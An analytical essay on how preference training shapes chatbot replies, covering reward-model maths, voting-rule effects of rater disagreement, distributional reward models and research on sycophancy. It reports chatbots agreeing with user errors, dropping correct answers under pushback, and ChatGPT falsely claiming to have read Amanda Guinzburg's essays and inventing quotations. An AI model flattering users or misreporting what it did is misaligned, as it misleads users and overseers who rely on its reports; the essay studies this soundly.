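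Appropriateness depends heavily on context. In an example that Leibo and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Railton, a woman staying with an old friend helps herself to food from the refrigerator but leaves the diaries on the bedroom shelf alone. She hardly thinks about either choice. Roles matter too. A man may joke about his father's failings and still be offended if a friend agrees too warmly. Standards of appropriateness are often arbitrary, can change quickly, and can be terrible. Leibo and colleagues point out that people once considered slavery appropriate.

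Leibo and colleagues propose that people meet such standards so easily because the brain does something like next-token prediction, which they call predictive pattern completion. A person in effect asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely completion is that she eats the apple, or the banana if she remembers that Bob asked her to save the apple for him.

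If this is right, a base model has already learned a good deal about appropriateness, because what people usually do in a situation is often what others expect of them. Feedback would then mainly determine which person the chatbot should complete the pattern for. But the theory isn't independent evidence that LLMs work like people, because it uses an LLM as its model of a person. Its proponents say they offer it as a useful way of talking, not as a description of how humans are.

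Their proposals for AI follow from the fact that appropriateness depends on context. They imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for writing comedy, that run on the same LLM. A user who opens the comedy app has accepted different norms, so a joke that would be rude in the first app is fine in the second. Many chatbots sound like a corporate helpline because they have no information about who is asking or why, and so can avoid offence only by being bland. The researchers therefore propose giving chatbots more information about the situation and letting communities adapt their own versions of a shared base model. These versions could keep learning from their users' approval and disapproval.

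They acknowledge that this could let an extremist network instruct its version to deny the Holocaust, and they see no single rule for when the provider of the base model should intervene. The proposals count against a simple form of the appropriateness answer. If appropriate replies differ between a comedy club and a kindergarten, an average over all contexts may suit neither.

### Three readings of "on average"

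Even in one context, the phrase "the replies people on average find appropriate" is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to tell her brother that she can't come to his wedding. Reply A advises her to phone him, and reply B advises her to write him a letter. When people compare the two, 60 per cent prefer A. The chatbot could be related to these judgements in three ways.

| What the system might do | Result for the two replies |
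|---|---|
| Reproduce the distribution of judgements | A 60 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent |
| Score the average judgement | A slightly higher number for A than for B |
| Seek high scores | A nearly every time |

A reward model scores replies. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply that wins 60 per cent of comparisons with another should have a reward that is higher by ln (0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model can therefore predict how the comparison will turn out, but it doesn't generate replies, such as advice to phone or write to someone.

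The chatbot has to give one of the replies. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.41 / β). If the two replies started out equally likely, β = 1 gives a factor of 1.5, and the chatbot advises phoning 60 per cent of the time, which matches the judgements exactly. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58, and the chatbot advises phoning about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only its replies could not tell that two people in five would rather it had suggested a letter.

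The match at β = 1 also depends on the starting model being equally likely to give either reply. If it advised phoning only 10 per cent of the time, the trained chatbot would advise it 14 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 86 per cent with β = 0.1.

The reward model is roughly like a shop's sales ledger, and the chatbot is more like the shop's shelf. If one jam outsells another by three jars to two, the ledger records both figures, but an owner with little shelf space stocks only the first jam. We can learn something about customers from the shelf, but it is a poor record of their tastes.

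"Average reply" is therefore a misleading name for what a chatbot produces. Any averaging is over judgements of replies, not over the phone call and the letter themselves, and the chatbot tends to produce whichever reply has the best average. The judgements come from hired raters and not, as Stone and Stojnić point out, from the current user.

### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula treats a 60–40 split among raters as noise, as if they all shared one scale and sometimes made mistakes in applying it, but often the raters actually disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, what instructions she had, or what mood she was in.

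They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way combines these hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other candidates. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, one reply gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

The rule can have odd results when there are more than two replies. Suppose a third reply, C, advises the sister to send a text message, and 60 per cent of raters rank the call first, the letter second and the text last. The other 40 per cent dislike phone calls, and rank the letter first, the text second and the call last.

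| Reply | Against the call | Against the letter | Against the text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: phone call | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: letter | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C: text message | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The call beats each of the other replies by 60 to 40, but the letter has the highest average. If we fit rewards to these comparisons, the letter's reward is about 0.31 higher than the call's. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the chatbot now recommends the letter about 95 per cent of the time. Before we added the text message, it recommended the call 98 per cent of the time, yet nobody has changed their mind about calls and letters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the general weakness that the Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

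The letter isn't obviously the wrong choice. Forty per cent of raters rank the call last and none rank the letter last, so "what people on average find fitting" may describe the letter better. Developers should be more concerned that the result depends on which other replies were in the comparison. In human feedback training, most of those replies come from the model itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that the model changes as the data come in, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates.

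The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour the call pretended to like the text better than the letter, the letter's average would fall to 40 per cent and the call would win. Hired contractors have little reason to do this, but organised users might. Leibo and colleagues recall the chatbot Tay, which a group of users deliberately taught to speak offensively.

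#### How much people care

A comparison shows which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly helps the well-off students but seriously harms those who need the grant.

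Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from a mention of the grant and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it then brings an average gain of 3.2 points, yet users prefer the reply without it in 80 per cent of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The standard method does rank replies by average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every reply. That condition fails here because one group cares far more than the other about this topic.

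Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always better. The researchers note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can record disagreement if it outputs a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on Anthropic's preference data, in which half the comparisons were judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the models which were which. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the replies rather than from hidden differences between judgements. In one version of the method, this share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data alone, and 53 per cent for the two together. The lower share for the combined data showed that the judgements followed two standards.

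This information can affect which replies rank higher. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and paired a harmful reply with a safe one for each prompt. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of the prompts. The figure for one of the new models fell to 13 per cent when the researchers ranked replies by the very bottom of their score distributions and ignored the average. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66 per cent, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model. A reply does well under this rule only if even its harshest likely judges would tolerate it.

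Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to predict what share of people would give a reply each of six labels, from helpful and harmless to unhelpful and harmful. Reinforcement learning requires a single score for each reply, so they gave each label a value and averaged the values, weighted by the predicted shares. A reply that everyone finds harmless and moderately helpful scores 0.5. A reply that seven people in eight find helpful and harmless, and the eighth finds unhelpful and harmful, also scores 0.5. The chatbot is therefore trained on the same score for both replies, even though the reward model predicts different shares of labels for them.

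The judgements also came from a commercial LLM, which is not quite what the title suggests. To save money, Li and colleagues had the LLM play various people, including rigorous scientists and impulsive teenagers. The same LLM evaluated the results. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn a distribution, but not that the distribution is that of a real crowd.

A chatbot could convey disagreement in other ways, two of which appear in a classification by Sorensen and colleagues that Leibo and colleagues discuss. It can set out the range of reasonable views in a single reply, for instance by saying that many people would phone but some brothers would rather have a letter. Or it can give different replies in proportion to the views of a population, which is most useful to social scientists who want to simulate that population. Only the second method would make the chatbot a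 model of the distribution of judgements, and it would be an odd way to answer someone who has asked for advice once.

### Fitting but false

ChatGPT misquoted Amanda Guinzburg in a 2025 conversation. She had asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it offered to find the strongest. When she asked how it would know, it said it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its emotional clarity. According to Stone and Stojnić, it had never retrieved the text.

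ChatGPT responded to Guinzburg's doubts only with reassurance. When she pointed out the invented quotations, it apologised and said that it could usually read articles on the website Medium but had trouble with those on Substack. This was misleading too, because it hadn't read the Medium articles either.

Each of these replies suits its place in the conversation. A nervous writer gets encouragement, a doubtful one gets reassurance, and an angry one gets an apology. A rater who saw only the transcript might well have preferred the praise to "I couldn't open the link". But Guinzburg was appalled once she knew the facts.

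A defender of the appropriateness answer could say that the praise was never appropriate, because no well-informed person would approve of it. That is a reasonable view of appropriateness, but the raters who train chatbots aren't always well informed. A chatbot trained by real people is therefore a flawed model of appropriateness if we define it as what perfectly informed judges would approve. The chatbot may be a good model if appropriateness is instead what real people approve, but it may still mislead its users.

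#### Evidence on sycophancy

One conversation can't show how common such behaviour is. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers use "sycophancy" to mean seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

All five chatbots gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it. When the researchers answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots sometimes abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

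In another test, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The researchers counted only poems that the chatbot could attribute correctly when asked directly. The chatbots still often repeated the user's mistake, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

To test whether people's preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature affected which reply people chose. The features predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6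 per cent. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

Training a chatbot to get high scores amplifies small preferences. By the calculation we used for the phone call, with β = 0.1, a reply with a 56 per cent chance of being preferred would make up 92 per cent of the chatbot's replies.

In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that corrected the user, along with persuasive ones that agreed. Claude 2's reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher in 45 per cent of cases. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and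 couldn't look anything up, so their choices are better evidence of how hard the truth was to recognise than of a taste for flattery.

Earlier training probably contributed to the problem too, because sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning for Claude 2 began. Some kinds of sycophancy then increased during the reinforcement learning. In a separate test, two kinds decreased when the researchers drew up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest.

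*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question using three collections of human preferences and a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This weakens the claim that people generally teach chatbots to flatter. It fits better with the view that approval and truth usually coincide in the data, except in particular cases, such as subjects the rater knows little about.

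### Do chatbots produce "bullshit"?

The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater draw a harsher conclusion in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They borrow the term from Harry Frankfurt, who argued that a liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. They argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. They think "hallucination" is a bad word for its false statements because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. On their account, the same process produces its true and false statements, with no concern for truth in either case.

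The Guinzburg conversation fits this description uncomfortably well. But "no concern for truth" can mean two things. If it means that ChatGPT doesn't care about anything, the same is true of a pocket calculator, and nobody calls a calculator's answers bullshit. If it means that the truth of a statement makes no difference to whether ChatGPT produces it, the evidence is against the claim. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it was truthful, and that the reward model usually scored the well-explained correction above the falsehood. Training on such scores pushes a system somewhat towards true statements, but least where raters can't tell whether a statement is true.

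Hicks and his co-authors could answer that a calculator's designers built it to be correct, while a chatbot's designers built it to be convincing. That answer makes the charge depend on how developers train a particular system. The charge is fair if a chatbot is rewarded only by people who never check its replies, and it becomes weaker as the training includes more checking.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge but denies that they base their replies on it. He describes what they learn as a hierarchy of patterns in text. Grammar is near the bottom. Above it is making sense, which rules out "the colour of that tree leaf is slow". Truth-telling is higher still and rules out the claim that leaves are mostly orange. Social and ethical behaviour are at the top. A network can in principle learn all of these because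 they are patterns in text, but he thinks that no amount of further training of this kind will make a chatbot's knowledge guide what it says.

The chatbot can name Donne as the poem's author when asked, yet it discusses Plath when the user misattributes the poem to her. This seems to support the view that a chatbot models which replies people find appropriate, but training may simply have rewarded going along with the user more than correcting him. If so, different rewards could reverse the result. When the same chatbot correctly answers a direct question about the poem, there seems little reason to deny that what it has stored about Donne affected the answer.

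### What the raters' average leaves out

The view that a chatbot models which replies people find appropriate assumes that it learns what people like from their comparisons of replies. Developers have added other sources of reward, some of which don't depend on what anyone likes.

#### Written principles

Even human raters may not be reporting their own tastes. Leibo and colleagues say that raters can function less like voters and more like jurors, because the developer gives them criteria to apply. Disagreement among voters shows that their preferences differ, but when jurors disagree about the same facts and the same law, some of them have probably made a mistake, or the law is unclear.

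Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, uses an AI system for some of the judging. Developers write principles in ordinary language, such as a rule against defamatory speech. An LLM compares replies according to these principles, and its judgements replace human comparisons in training. According to Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2's reward model was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

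A chatbot trained this way still models a standard of appropriateness, one written by its developers and interpreted by an LLM. It might follow a principle that most people would reject. Human opinion influences that standard through the developers who wrote the principles and the text from which the AI judge learned what words like "defamatory" mean, not through a poll of what people find appropriate.

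#### Answers a program can check

Mathematics is the clearest example of why "average reply" is the wrong description. Suppose a model answers a difficult problem correctly in 10 attempts out of 100 and makes the same tempting mistake in 60. The most common answer is wrong, and raters who can't follow the argument may prefer it too. Now suppose a program scores the replies without using anyone's opinion of them, giving 1 point for the correct answer and 0 for any other. With β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, and the model gets the problem right about 94 per cent of the time.

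Developers train models this way, including Olmo 3. Stone and Stojnić argue that having a model write out its reasoning before the answer changes little, because the same reward model still guides the choice of output. Their argument holds when rewards come only from predicted preferences, but not when a system is rewarded for correct answers.

Such rewards measure only part of what makes a reply good. If the program checks only the final number, a correct answer from bad reasoning gets the full reward. No program can determine whether a letter to a brother is warm enough. The best way to explain a proof to a twelve-year-old still depends on what suits the listener, however the system found the proof.

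#### A consistent character

Developers also decide what kind of speaker a chatbot should seem to be. For example, Leibo and colleagues say that developers choose whether it speaks formally, whether it presents itself as a robot or a friend, and whether it ever claims to have feelings. They regard demonstrations and human feedback as tools for this kind of product design, not as a way to find out what people in general prefer.

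Consistency of character shows only across many replies, so comparing replies one pair at a time can miss it. If one user loves a novel and another hates it, and both ask a chatbot for its opinion, raters may prefer praise in the first conversation and mockery in the second. A chatbot that gave both replies would please raters each time but would have no stable character. To make it equally candid with both users, developers have to reward candour even where raters would have preferred agreement.

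A base model can play many characters, and this further training makes one of them the default. Leibo and colleagues think that using one manner everywhere, usually that of a polite company representative, wastes much of what these systems could do. They would rather a kindergarten teacher's assistant and a comedy writer's assistant had different manners, even if the same network ran both.
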